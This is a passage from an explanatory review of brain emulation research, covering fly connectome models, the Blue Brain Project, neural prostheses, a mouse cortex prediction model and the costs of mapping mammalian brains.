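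The image-recognition networks described in the last section became worse models of a monkey's brain as they became more accurate. Those networks could use any wiring and any clues that raised their scores, whereas the fly network had to solve its task with the fly's own wiring. This may be why the fly network became more like the animal as it got better at the task. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result suggests that training on a task alone will not always be enough, and that recordings from some of the neurons could help to choose between versions of a network.

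The method also requires researchers to know what task the circuit performs. Decades of experiments had established this for motion vision, but researchers have no such description for most of a fly's brain, let alone a human's. Byrnes could reasonably count this in his favour, since the model worked because its builders knew what the circuit does. Those who prefer copying could answer that the builders needed only a rough idea of the function, and that training found the rest.

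Agreeing with 26 existing studies is also a little less impressive than predicting something new. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist at Princeton, has made a new prediction for others to test. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), he uses wiring alone to argue that six types of cell in the fly's visual system help it to see shapes, and that these cells respond to the local orientation of what the fly sees. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* quotes him as saying that models like these are the start of "an entirely new field", but also reports that neuroscientists still disagree about how much structure reveals about function.

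### Eon Systems' fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, released a video of a simulated fly stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". According to Futurism, the company had connected a brain model based on Shiu's earlier work to NeuroMechFly v2, a simulated fly body from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne.

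How much of the behaviour came from the brain model depends on the connections between brain and body, and the connectome can't have supplied all of these. FlyWire's map covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where circuits coordinate the legs in response to commands from the brain. Eon's developers therefore had to supply whatever turned brain activity into leg movements. They also had to decide which events in the virtual world would stimulate which sensory neurons. The evidence that the brain model produced the behaviour is stronger for drinking than for walking, because the motor neurons that extend the proboscis are in the brain and Shiu's team had already tested the pathway to them.

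Outsiders couldn't check how Eon had made these connections. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had published its code for the brain, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not the new part, the code that linked the brain to the body. The blogger chemicalmind spent about three days trying to recreate part of the demonstration and wrote in *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* that the company's description of its methods wasn't very helpful.

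The most pointed scientific response came from the University of Washington. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a fly's body the brain of a worm. They connected the body's 148 position and movement sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. Only this network learned, and the worm's synapses stayed fixed.

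The result walked very much like a fly. Brunton and her co-authors say that this teaches us nothing about either animal, because "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". They conclude that combining a brain model with a body model, even when each is accurate, is only meaningful if the brain model's inputs and outputs connect to the right sensors and muscles.

*eLife* published the paper with its reviews, and the reviewers raised some good objections. Worms move by rhythmic bending, so the worm's circuits might have contributed a useful rhythm. Brunton and colleagues report that the neurons' activity was cyclic because signals from the stepping legs drove it, which makes a contribution from the circuits less likely. Behaviours that aren't rhythmic, such as finding one's way by sight, might be harder to fake. The authors say a randomly connected network would have done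 as well as the worm's connectome, but they didn't test this. The reviewers asked them to try a random network and a shuffled connectome, but the version published in August 2026 includes neither.

One of the reviewers also asked how anyone could have recognised the model as meaningless without knowing how it was built. The feeding experiments suggest comparing what happens when researchers activate or silence a particular neuron in the model and the same neuron in a living fly. Nobody could run this test on the sphinx, because the worm's neurons have no counterparts in a fly.

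The sphinx shows that a convincing video is almost no evidence for or against Eon's claim, though the sphinx doesn't directly refute that claim. Wissner-Gross says that the brain's own circuits drive his fly, in contrast to earlier work that used reinforcement learning, but without the missing code nobody can tell how much the developers' additions contributed. The reviewer who discussed Eon at greatest length called the word "uploading" deceptive, and thought that the same criticism applies to more carefully documented models whose builders use reinforcement learning to fill in missing parameters.

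### The male fly and the video games

A later connectome of a male fly removes one of the obstacles because it includes both the brain and the nerve cord (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, September 2026). A modeller can now follow a signal from a sense organ through the brain to the motor neurons of the legs.

Public accounts disagree about how many synapses the map contains. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives 124 million synaptic connections and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* gives 125 million. The preprint of the paper, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, explains where such figures come from:

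| What the preprint counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 166,691 |
| Types of neuron | 11,691 |
| Sites that release neurotransmitter | 46 million |
| Sites that receive it | 312 million |
| Share of connections with both ends on a checked neuron | 40.1% |
| Pairs of neurons with a connection, counted by direction | 25.6 million |

Each releasing site in a fly usually faces several receiving sites, about seven on average here. 40.1% of 312 million is about 125 million, so the public figures seem to count only connections that researchers could trace to a known neuron at both ends.

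That leaves about 60% of the detected connections out of any model built on this map. Most of the loss is on the receiving side, where branches can be very fine. If the losses were random, a modeller could correct the average by raising the constant c, but weak connections would still be unreliable. A connection with 10 real synapses would appear in the map with 4 on average, give or take 1.5, an error of nearly 40%, compared with about 12% for a connection with 100 synapses. Such random errors largely cancel over many inputs, as calculated earlier, but if some types of cell had finer branches than others, all of their inputs would appear too weak in the map. Automatic detection adds further errors. In tests, about 18% of the connections it found were not real, and it missed about 19% of the real ones.

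The number of unknowns is more encouraging. Giving each of the male fly's neurons its own gain and threshold leaves 333,382 values to find, but using the same values for all cells of a type reduces that to 23,382. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the neurons to types in earlier maps of other flies, so researchers could combine measurements from many flies to find these values. The shared values would miss what an individual fly has learned, since learning can change some cells of a type and not others.

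Within days of the release, hobbyists had connected the map to video games. According to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), Alex Wormuth used each frame of *Doom* to stimulate the model's sensory neurons, translated the resulting activity into game controls, and stimulated two dopamine neurons whenever the player took damage. In a version of *Super Mario 64* by Jessica Paquette, Mario jumped and repeatedly bumped into walls.

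Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly. He looked at those demonstrations whose source he could find, and concluded that most of them don't show a complete path from sensation to action. The developer of a fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said it was overtrained on one song. It can't play others, and it makes little use of what it sees. Other developers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the digital sphinx, or changed the strengths of the connectome's connections during training. Mineault thinks the connectome is irrelevant in such cases, though he is glad that the public is playing with real scientific data.

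The connectome also doesn't contain a rule for how dopamine changes synapses, as the *Doom* fly illustrates. In living flies, dopamine neurons help teach the animal what to avoid, but stimulating them in the model can't teach it anything unless a developer adds such a rule.

More careful work on movement appeared in November 2026. According to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), Mason McGill of Janelia presented a model at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience that connects the fly's wiring to a detailed virtual body. His team linked each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to their sensory neurons. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn left or right, neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating the same model neurons while the virtual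 fly was walking forward made it turn.

This is better evidence than any of the games, because it compares identified neurons and tests what those neurons cause. It is still preliminary. Other researchers were waiting for the team to release the model, and the team used machine learning to fill in what the connectome lacks. 许 mentions no comparison with shuffled wiring, which would show how much the real wiring contributed.

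### Which omissions were harmless

The two fly models from 2024 leave out most of the details that opponents of simple models consider essential, yet many of their predictions were right. The table lists the details the models could do without and where leaving out the same details has not been tested.

| Omission | Worked without it | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of dendrites | Taste responses, feeding, antennal grooming, motion vision | Learning that depends on events in a single branch |
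| Differences between cells of one type | The same behaviours | Habits and memories of an individual fly |
| Neuromodulators | Immediate responses in one fixed state | Hunger, sleep, courtship, aggression |
| Changes in synapses | Immediate responses to a stimulus | Anything the fly has to learn |
| Glia | The same immediate responses | Slow changes in behaviour, such as giving up |

Leaving these mechanisms out was "harmless" only in the sense that the models gave the right answers without them, perhaps because a fitted constant made up for what was missing. Nobody has shown that adding them would make no difference. A more informative test would be to add one mechanism to a working model and see whether its predictions improve. The worm atlas already gives reason to expect that adding neuromodulators would improve them, because anatomical models of the worm miss signals that its neuropeptides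 carry.

These results support the view that essential structure is enough for fast, innate responses in a small brain. They hardly bear on learning, where the case for fine detail is strongest. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed training an insect, scanning it and looking for the memory in the emulation, which would directly test whether that detail is needed. Flies are well suited to this experiment because they learn to avoid a smell paired with electric shocks, and the synapses that change lie mostly in a well-studied structure called the mushroom body.

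Researchers could train some flies to avoid the smell, leave others untrained, map their brains, and present the smell to an emulation of each fly. If only the emulations of trained flies avoided it, the maps must have captured the memory. If all the emulations behaved alike, the model's rules might be wrong, or the training might have changed synapses in a way that electron micrographs don't show, as with the silent synapses mentioned earlier.

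## Whether single brain regions can be replicated

Nobody has a complete connectome of any mammal, so researchers can't model a whole mouse brain the way Shiu's team modelled a fly's. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and according to the Allen Institute, existing models cover only certain regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. Copying one region is a smaller job, but it is harder to tell whether the copy works. Researchers can check a model of a fly's brain against behaviour such as feeding, but a piece of cortex has no behaviour of its own.

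Some researchers have rebuilt a brain region from its cells, others have made devices that perform part of its function, and others have trained neural networks to predict its activity. In general, the more of a region researchers have tried to include, the less clear it is whether they succeeded.

### The Blue Brain Project's piece of rat cortex

The most detailed attempt came from the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram led at the Swiss university EPFL from 2005 to the end of 2024. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a two-week-old rat's cortex, in the area that handles touch on the hind limb. The model is a column about 2 mm tall and 0.4 mm across, with about 31,000 neurons. Each neuron is a compartment model with up to 13 kinds of active ion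 channel, which puts the whole model at about level 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's list.

The team had much less data than the model needed. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain, traced the full shapes of 1,009, and made more by slightly changing the angles and lengths of the branches. Nobody had mapped the wiring, so they inferred it:

1. They placed the neurons in the right layers, at the densities they had measured.
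2. They found every spot where one cell's axon came close enough to another's dendrite to form a synapse, about 638 million in all.
3. They deleted some of these contacts at random.
4. They deleted every connection that consisted of too few contacts, because connected neurons in real cortex usually share several synapses.
5. They deleted further connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements.

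This left about 37 million synapses, fewer than 6% of the possible contacts, in about 8 million connections. The wiring diagram is plausible but doesn't match that of any actual rat. The team built 42 versions from measurements of five animals and their average, and the versions differed in which neurons were connected.

Building the model exposed at least one error in the literature. Published estimates of 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre were too low to account for the known number of synapses. Markram and his co-authors counted again and found about 109,000.

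They then ran the model with different amounts of calcium outside the cells, which changes how readily synapses release their transmitter. With a lot of calcium, the whole column fired in synchrony. With less, the neurons fired out of step, and the change from one state to the other was abrupt. Experiments on real slices confirmed this. Near the point of change, the model also reproduced several findings from living animals:

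- Some groups of three neurons fired in a precise order after a stimulus.
- Some neurons fired along with the rest of the population, and others fired independently of it.
- Excitation and inhibition rose and fell together and largely cancelled out, which left the neurons' firing uncorrelated.

The team emphasise that they did not tune any parameters to get these results. This makes the matches more impressive, but they still had to choose a calcium level, and the ordered groups of three disappeared when they lowered it further.

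The model left out glia, neuromodulation, the direct electrical junctions between some neurons, and plasticity, so it couldn't learn. It also failed to reproduce the "up" and "down" states of real cortex, which alternates between activity and near silence, most obviously in deep sleep. Markram and colleagues suggest that these states may require the thalamus, other parts of the cortex or neuromodulators. If so, even a perfect copy of the column wouldn't produce them when run on its own.

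### How anyone would know that it worked

Sebastian Seung objected to the project before the 2015 paper. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, he wrote that it lacked "a well-defined criterion for judging success". In 2009 Markram had publicly called a rival cat-brain simulation at IBM a scam because its neurons were too simple. Seung thought this accusation cast doubt on Markram's own work too, since anyone can simulate a great many equations and claim that they resemble a brain. One could test a finished emulation by asking whether people can tell it from the original, but that test doesn't show whether an unfinished emulation is getting closer.

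Seung also criticised the project's assumption that synapses form, with some probability, wherever axons and dendrites meet. He suspected that connectomes would reveal many exceptions.

The project's main answer was to check the model at every stage against data its builders had not used. Cell densities, protein stains, single-neuron responses and the activity of the whole column each had to match separate measurements. In Technology Networks' *The Markram Interviews Part Two*, Markram adds that a simulation can reveal the mechanism behind a phenomenon if the model is close to a replica and shows that phenomenon. This allows the project to succeed on one phenomenon at a time. But Seung asked how anyone could establish that the model is close to a replica, and showing the right phenomenon isn't enough, because Prinz, Bucher and Marder's lobster models showed the right rhythm with very different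 internal settings.

Viktor Jirsa, who led part of the Human Brain Project, a larger European programme that Markram had helped to launch, thinks Seung's demand is justified. In *Say What Was Not Said*, a commentary on a documentary about Markram, Jirsa (2021) is not much impressed by the waves of activity that spread through the simulations without anyone programming them. He says most theorists could have predicted such waves from the network's architecture with pencil and paper.

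But Jirsa doesn't think comparing a model with an animal's behaviour is an easy solution, because neuroscientists lack a good definition of behaviour for anything more complicated than the reflexes of simple invertebrates. He prefers practical tests where they exist. For example, researchers are running a clinical trial to test whether models of individual patients' brains can help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, which the models could do without being emulations.

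Jirsa also points out that the differences between synapses of the same kind may be stored information rather than noise. A model that matches only the synapses' average and spread would lose that information. The Blue Brain wiring is statistical in this sense, which is a serious problem for copying a particular rat but a smaller one for copying a generic rat.

The 2015 model did fairly well as a laboratory tool, since it made predictions that experiments confirmed. But nobody had shown that it could do what the brain region does for a rat, and there was no test of whether it replicated the region. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that there were still no standard criteria for evaluating emulations. They want tests to include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interventions, as well as predictions of activity.

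### The larger model and the end of the project

The project's later work answered some of these objections. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model about 140 times as large as the earlier one, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses in eight neighbouring areas of rat cortex.

A piece of cortex without the rest of the brain is missing most of its input. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* notes that the cells in its model of 211,712 neurons still lacked most of their synapses. Isbister and colleagues compensated for the missing input by injecting random fluctuations into every cell body, independently for each cell. They adjusted ten numbers until each layer fired at a chosen fraction of the rates recorded in animals. They aimed below the recorded rates because electrodes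 tend to pick up the most active cells. They did not change the strengths of the model's own synapses to get the right activity.

With the same settings, they reproduced five published experiments, including some in which the original researchers activated particular neurons with light or disabled a pathway. They had used two of the five to calibrate the model, so only three were independent tests. This still answers Seung better than the 2015 model did, because a model is less likely to match the results of several different interventions by accident than to match one pattern of activity.

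Seung was right about the wiring. An electron-microscope map of mouse cortex showed that some inhibitory neurons preferentially contact other neurons near the cell body, and that others mainly contact inhibitory neurons. Deleting chance contacts without regard to cell type can't produce these patterns. Isbister and his co-authors rewired a version of the model to include them and recalibrated the missing input. The network still worked, but its response to a simulated flick of a whisker was now stronger in the upper layers, slightly weaker in the deepest ones and later in every layer. The original wiring was therefore good enough to produce realistic activity, but more detailed results changed with the wiring.

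None of this shows that the model needed its compartments and ion channels. A team at the Allen Institute (Billeh and colleagues, 2020) tested this more directly by building two versions of its model of mouse visual cortex with the same connections, one with detailed neurons and one with point neurons. Both produced similar distributions of firing rates. This is weak evidence that simple neurons are enough for fast activity in mammals too, because the team had adjusted synaptic strengths to match recordings, which could hide the effects of missing detail, and because a distribution of firing rates doesn't show which neuron fires when.

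The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines the project's success as overcoming most of the obstacles to building models of mouse brains semi-automatically, and describes the models as averages rather than exact twins of any particular brain. By that standard the project largely succeeded, and it left behind tools that others can use. For instance, *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* uses part of the cortex model to study what produces an electrical signal that researchers record from outside the brain. But according to Scientific American, Markram had promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain within ten years, and the project never came close.

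### A device that assists the hippocampus

A prosthesis is easier to judge than a simulation because it is meant to improve something measurable. The best-known memory prosthesis acts on the hippocampus, most of which Henry Molaison lost. Signals in the hippocampus pass from an area called CA3 to another called CA1. Theodore Berger, Dong Song and colleagues at the University of Southern California developed a model that predicts the spikes of CA1 neurons from those of CA3 neurons, without representing the cells between the electrodes or their synapses.

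In simplified form, the model calculates a drive w for each CA1 neuron at each moment t:

w(t) = c + Σᵢ Σₛ kᵢ(s) · xᵢ(t − s) + Σₛ h(s) · y(t − s) + pairs + noise

Here xᵢ is 1 when CA3 neuron i spikes and 0 otherwise, and kᵢ(s) is the effect of a spike that occurred s milliseconds earlier. y is the CA1 neuron's own past spikes, and h(s) is their effect, which can stop the cell from firing again too soon. The "pairs" terms cover cases where two input spikes close together have more or less effect than they would separately. The model predicts a spike when w crosses a threshold. The researchers fit c, k, h and the pair terms to recordings from each individual, which makes this a functional model.

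Berger's group first tested the system in rats that had to remember which of two levers they had pressed. In a 2011 study, the group used a drug to disrupt normal signalling in the hippocampus, which made the rats' memory worse. Stimulating CA1 in the patterns that the model calculated restored much of the lost performance. This experiment came closer to replacing a connection than anything the group has done in humans.

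In 2018, a team led by Robert Hampson at Wake Forest tested the stimulation in eight people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. Each person saw an image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. While the person looked at the image, the electrodes stimulated CA1 in a pattern that the model calculated. Memory improved by 37% over baseline, and by 35% in a second test that used photographs the patients had seen up to 75 minutes earlier.

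The patients' own hippocampus was still there and did nearly all of the processing, so it is misleading to call the device an artificial hippocampus, as news reports often did. Human CA1 contains more than ten million neurons, and the electrodes could record at most a few dozen cells. Imposing the model's patterns improved memory, which suggests that the model captured something about the patterns the hippocampus uses, but not that the device could form memories if the hippocampus were gone.

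Later results were more mixed. In 2024 Brent Roeder, Hampson and colleagues tested a related method in 14 patients, using a fixed stimulation pattern for each category of image, such as animals or tools. Stimulation significantly changed memory in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements were almost twice as common as declines. In patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the figure was about 38%, with more than four improvements for every decline. This is promising as a treatment, but a device that sometimes makes memory worse is evidently not yet a good model of what the hippocampus would have done.

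### A synthetic circuit for one reflex

The closest thing to a replacement is for a small part of the cerebellum. If an animal repeatedly hears a tone shortly before a puff of air hits its eye, it learns to blink at the tone, just in time for the puff. According to the standard theory, it works like this:

1. Signals about the tone reach the cerebellum's Purkinje cells through a very large number of weak synapses.
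2. Signals about the air puff reach the same cells from a structure in the brainstem called the inferior olive.
3. Whenever the two coincide, the synapses that the tone has just activated become weaker.
4. After many repetitions, the Purkinje cells fall silent shortly after the tone starts.
5. These cells normally inhibit the neurons that cause a blink, so the eyelid closes when they fall silent.

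An anaesthetised rat can't learn to blink at a tone that predicts a puff of air. In 2014 Ivan Herreros, Paul Verschure and colleagues connected such a rat to a computer model of the cerebellar circuit. Electrodes picked up signals about the tone and the puff from two structures that feed the cerebellum, and the model's output stimulated the nucleus that controls the eyelid. The rat began to blink at the tone. When the researchers stopped giving the puffs, the response faded, as it does in a normal animal. The recorded signals drifted over time and interfered with learning, so the team designed an improved model and tested it on recordings. In 2015 Roni Hogri and colleagues reported a similar result in anaesthetised rats, with the learning rule built into a chip.

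The rats' own circuit was still in place, silenced by the anaesthetic, but within this one task the device did the whole job instead of helping the tissue to do it. It also learned, which neither Shiu's fly model nor the 2015 Blue Brain model could do, and it needed only one simple rule for changing synapses. This is some evidence against the view that learning always requires a lot of molecular detail, although the experiments didn't test whether a rat would still respond correctly weeks later.

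As with the fly's motion vision, decades of work had already shown what the circuit does. The researchers left out the cerebellum's other roles, including those in walking and balance.

### Predicting the activity of a mouse's visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues modelled how neurons respond without modelling their parts, the opposite of Blue Brain's approach. They showed film clips to eight mice and recorded about 900 minutes of activity from tens of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. They then trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response from the film, the mouse's gaze direction and pupil size, and whether it was running.

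The network has a large core that all the mice share and smaller parts fitted to each mouse and neuron. To model a new mouse, the team kept the core fixed and trained only the smaller parts, which took much less data than training the whole network from scratch. The core evidently captured features that mice have in common.

They also tested the network on kinds of image that were not in its training data, such as moving dots and patterns of noise, and it still predicted the neurons' responses well. A network that had only memorised how neurons respond to films would probably have failed. The values that the network learned for each neuron even helped to predict the cell's anatomical type and some of its connections.

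A neuron never responds in exactly the same way twice, so the usual measure of accuracy corrects for this:

r(normalised) = r / r(max)

Here r is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, and r(max) is the highest correlation any model could reach given the neuron's own variability. If r is 0.4 and r(max) is 0.5, the model scores 0.8. Wang and colleagues' model scored higher than earlier models but well below 1, so it still misses some of the repeatable part of the response.

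Even a score of 1 would not make the network a replica of visual cortex. Calcium signals are too slow to show the timing of individual spikes. The mice had their heads fixed and didn't have to use what they saw to do anything. The network doesn't change with experience as a mouse's cortex does. Unlike the network that Lappalainen and colleagues built with a fly's own wiring, its internal connections don't correspond to the animal's. Silencing a group of neurons in a mouse changes their neighbours' activity, but deleting the same neurons from the network's output leaves its predictions for those neighbours unchanged.

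OmniMouse, a 2026 successor from an overlapping group of researchers, used recordings from about 3 million neurons in 73 mice. It can also forecast neural activity from earlier activity and infer what the mouse is doing. Its accuracy kept improving with more data, but making the network larger soon stopped helping, so data is still the main limit even for one of the most thoroughly recorded parts of any mammal's brain.

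### From parts to a whole brain

Replicating brain regions one at a time and then joining them together would be harder than what engineers have done so far, because the existing replicas exchange very little with their surroundings.

| Replica | What goes in | What comes out | Where the rest of the brain comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellar circuit | Signals about one tone and one air puff | A command to blink | The living rat |
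| Hippocampal prosthesis | Spikes from a few CA3 neurons | Pulses at a few points in CA1 | The living patient |
| Network for mouse visual cortex | Film, gaze, pupil size, running | Predicted calcium signals | Nothing, since nobody connects it to a brain |
| Blue Brain cortex | Simulated thalamic fibres and random noise | Spikes | Mostly the random noise |

If a replica has two inputs and one output, researchers can try nearly every combination of inputs that matters and check whether it responds correctly. But a typical area of cortex exchanges signals with dozens of other regions through a huge number of fibres, so no experiment could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible input patterns. Nobody knows how to interpret the signals in most of those fibres, so researchers often couldn't tell whether an output was wrong.

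The living brain also makes up for a replica's faults. Cochlear implants let many deaf people understand speech, although they use only about 20 electrodes to stimulate a nerve of some 30,000 fibres. Speech often sounds strange at first and becomes clearer over months, partly because the brain learns to interpret the new signals. If engineers replaced the rest of the brain too, the other replicas would have to adapt to the faults, and they would need accurate learning rules to do so.

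Loops are a further problem, because regions of the brain mostly send signals back to those they receive them from. Suppose that regions A and B excite each other. Each extra unit of activity in A adds a units to B, each extra unit in B adds b units to A, and A also receives an outside input I. A's activity settles at

A = I / (1 − ab)

If a and b are both 0.95, A settles at about 10 times its input. If both replicas respond 3% too strongly, A settles at more than 23 times its input. If they respond 6% too strongly, ab is greater than 1 and the activity grows until something else stops it. Testing each replica separately on recorded inputs would have shown it to be 97% or 94% accurate.

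Some loops keep errors small. If A excites B and B inhibits A, A's activity settles at I / (1 + ab). With a and b both equal to 2, making each 3% too strong lowers A's activity by less than 5%. Cortex has a lot of inhibition, and real neurons slowly adjust their own excitability, both of which can limit errors. Whether errors grow or stay small depends on the circuit, and the only reliable way to find out is to connect the replicas and run them.

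Isbister and colleagues did something close to this. They calibrated the missing input on a seven-column piece of cortex, then used the same settings for all eight areas, where longer connections gave the average neuron 45% more synapses. Four of the five runs were stable. In the fifth, which had the highest target firing rate, bursts of activity spread through the whole network. Even in the stable runs, some areas fired more than intended. They treat this as a prediction that the real region can't sustain higher rates, but it could equally be a fault in the model that appears only at the larger scale. They would need recordings from the whole region to tell which.

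An earlier model of the entire human cortex, by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, had a related problem. The review *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* describes the model as extremely sensitive to its starting state. Real brains may be chaotic too, so this sensitivity is not necessarily a fault, but it makes mistakes harder to find because even a perfect model would soon diverge from the brain.

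Some people hope to avoid most of this work by perfecting one piece of cortex and copying it many times, but a piece that works correctly in one place may not work correctly with the inputs it gets in another. Kurzweil's claim that the cortex repeats a single module about a billion times, which encourages this hope, is partly true. Most of the cortex has six layers and similar types of cell, and Isbister and colleagues used the same cell shapes and electrical properties in all eight of their areas. But the areas behaved differently, with higher firing rates in the upper-limb area, and the team traced much of the variation to the longer connections.

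Real areas also differ more than the ones in that model. In monkeys, the primary visual cortex has a far higher density of neurons than other areas, and pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex have several times as many spines as those in the visual cortex. Even if two areas started out identical, they would store different things. A copy of the visual cortex put in place of a language area would contain knowledge about edges and motion rather than words.

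Experiments on ferrets suggest that the rules by which the cortex develops and learns might be worth copying instead. In newborn animals, Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes to the part of the thalamus that normally serves hearing. The auditory cortex developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, much as the visual cortex does, although its map was less orderly. Different areas therefore seem to share many of these rules. Someone who had the rules could perhaps grow many different areas from one generic piece of cortex by giving each the right connections and experience. But none of the cortex models described here contains such rules, and the cerebellar circuit has only the one it needs for blinking.

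## What it would cost to map a brain

Nobody has a complete connectome of any mammal, in large part because of the cost. At 2023 prices, a mouse connectome would have cost at least $8 billion, most of it wages for people correcting a computer's mistakes. That cost is falling quickly, but a human brain is still far too expensive to map. The price depends heavily on what the copy has to contain.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

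The work has five steps:

1. **Fixing.** Chemicals pumped through the blood vessels stabilise the brain's structure as the animal dies.
2. **Slicing or expanding.** For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals and cut it into sections, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick. For expansion microscopy, they embed thicker slices in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue to as much as 20 times its original width, so that a light microscope can pick out synapses.
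3. **Imaging.** Microscopes photograph all of it, at about 10 to 20 nanometres per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel).
4. **Tracing.** Software aligns the images and works out which voxels belong to the same neuron.
5. **Proofreading.** People find and fix the places where the software has broken one neuron into pieces (a split error) or joined two neurons together (a merge error).

The best-known mammalian example is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, a five-hundredth of a mouse brain. According to BioTechniques' *What is connectomics?*, researchers cut it into more than 25,000 layers, and software reconstructed over 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. About 100,000 of those cells are neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully proofread only about 1,700 of them.

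Proofreading takes so long because axons are long and thin. With sections 20 nanometres thick, 1 millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 images. If the software goes wrong with probability p at each image, the chance that it follows the whole millimetre correctly is

(1 − p)^50,000

With one error per 100,000 images, this is about 61%. With one per 10,000, it is less than 1%.

The software can make more errors in larger neurons, so they take longer to proofread. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* puts proofreading the FlyWire map at 33 person-years, or about 28 minutes per neuron. A large mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

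### The price of a neuron

The first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million for 302 neurons. Recent projects on larval zebrafish have cost roughly $100 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues use budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. Those budgets allow about $14 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons and $1.16 for each of a human's 86 billion. Schons also considers a human connectome for $1 billion, which would allow about one cent per neuron.

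Zanichelli and his co-authors project that costs will approach about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would meet both of their thresholds. But this trend is based on small animals, and the work needed to map a neuron varies. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

Maps also differ in how complete they are, and part of the low price of a fly neuron comes from stopping proofreading early. The male fly's map leaves out about 60% of the detected connections. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons in that map, raising the share of connections captured by 1.3 percentage points. Doing this by hand would have taken four person-years. If the remaining 60% were equally hard to recover, recovering them by hand would take about 185 more person-years, several times the work that went into proofreading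 FlyWire.

### The bill for a mouse

In 2023 the medical charity Wellcome published *Scaling up connectomics*, a plan for mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes. The plan recommended this as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years and estimated that proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. The table combines the costs that Schons quotes from the plan with a figure for alignment and automatic tracing from *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024), which adapts the same plan.

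| Step | Whole mouse brain | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $3–4 |
| Alignment and automatic tracing | about $800 million | $11 |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $100–300 |

Proofreading is 88% to 95% of the total cost. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives Wellcome's overall estimate as $10 billion over about 15 years, which is within the range of total costs.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same plan for a much lower figure, saying that proofreading a mouse brain could cost "upwards of $1 billion". This makes more sense as a loose lower bound than as a total, because a total of $1 billion would be $14 per neuron, and they estimate that proofreading only the local branches of one cortical neuron's axon costs $400.

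Wages could explain much of the gap. Zanichelli and his co-authors assume outsourced proofreaders at $10 an hour, and at that rate Wellcome's 100,000 person-years would cost about $2 billion. The range of $7 to $21 billion implies $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, which is closer to what trained staff cost in a rich country. The higher range is safer for planning because 100,000 person-years allows only about three hours per neuron. The average neuron should take well below 40 hours to proofread, since more than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are small, but three hours is still not a generous allowance.

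### What PATHFINDER changes

In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, an AI system designed to reduce the largest cost, proofreading. It generates many possible ways of joining fragments into neurons. A second network, trained on thousands of human-checked reconstructions, then scores the results by how closely they resemble real neurons and rejects implausible ones. Its developers reported that proofreaders could work 84 times as fast.

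If proofreading becomes g times as fast and nothing else changes, then

total cost = imaging + automatic tracing + proofreading / g

With g = 84, proofreading a mouse brain would cost $83 million to $250 million, or about $1.20 to $3.60 per neuron. The whole map would cost roughly $1.1 billion to $1.35 billion, close to the $1 billion threshold, and automatic tracing would become the largest expense.

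Dividing Wellcome's estimate by 84 is probably too generous, though. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 3,600 person-years. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, write that cutting PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4% would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain, which also implies about 3,600 in total if effort is proportional to errors. (The two figures agree so closely that they probably come from the same measurement.)

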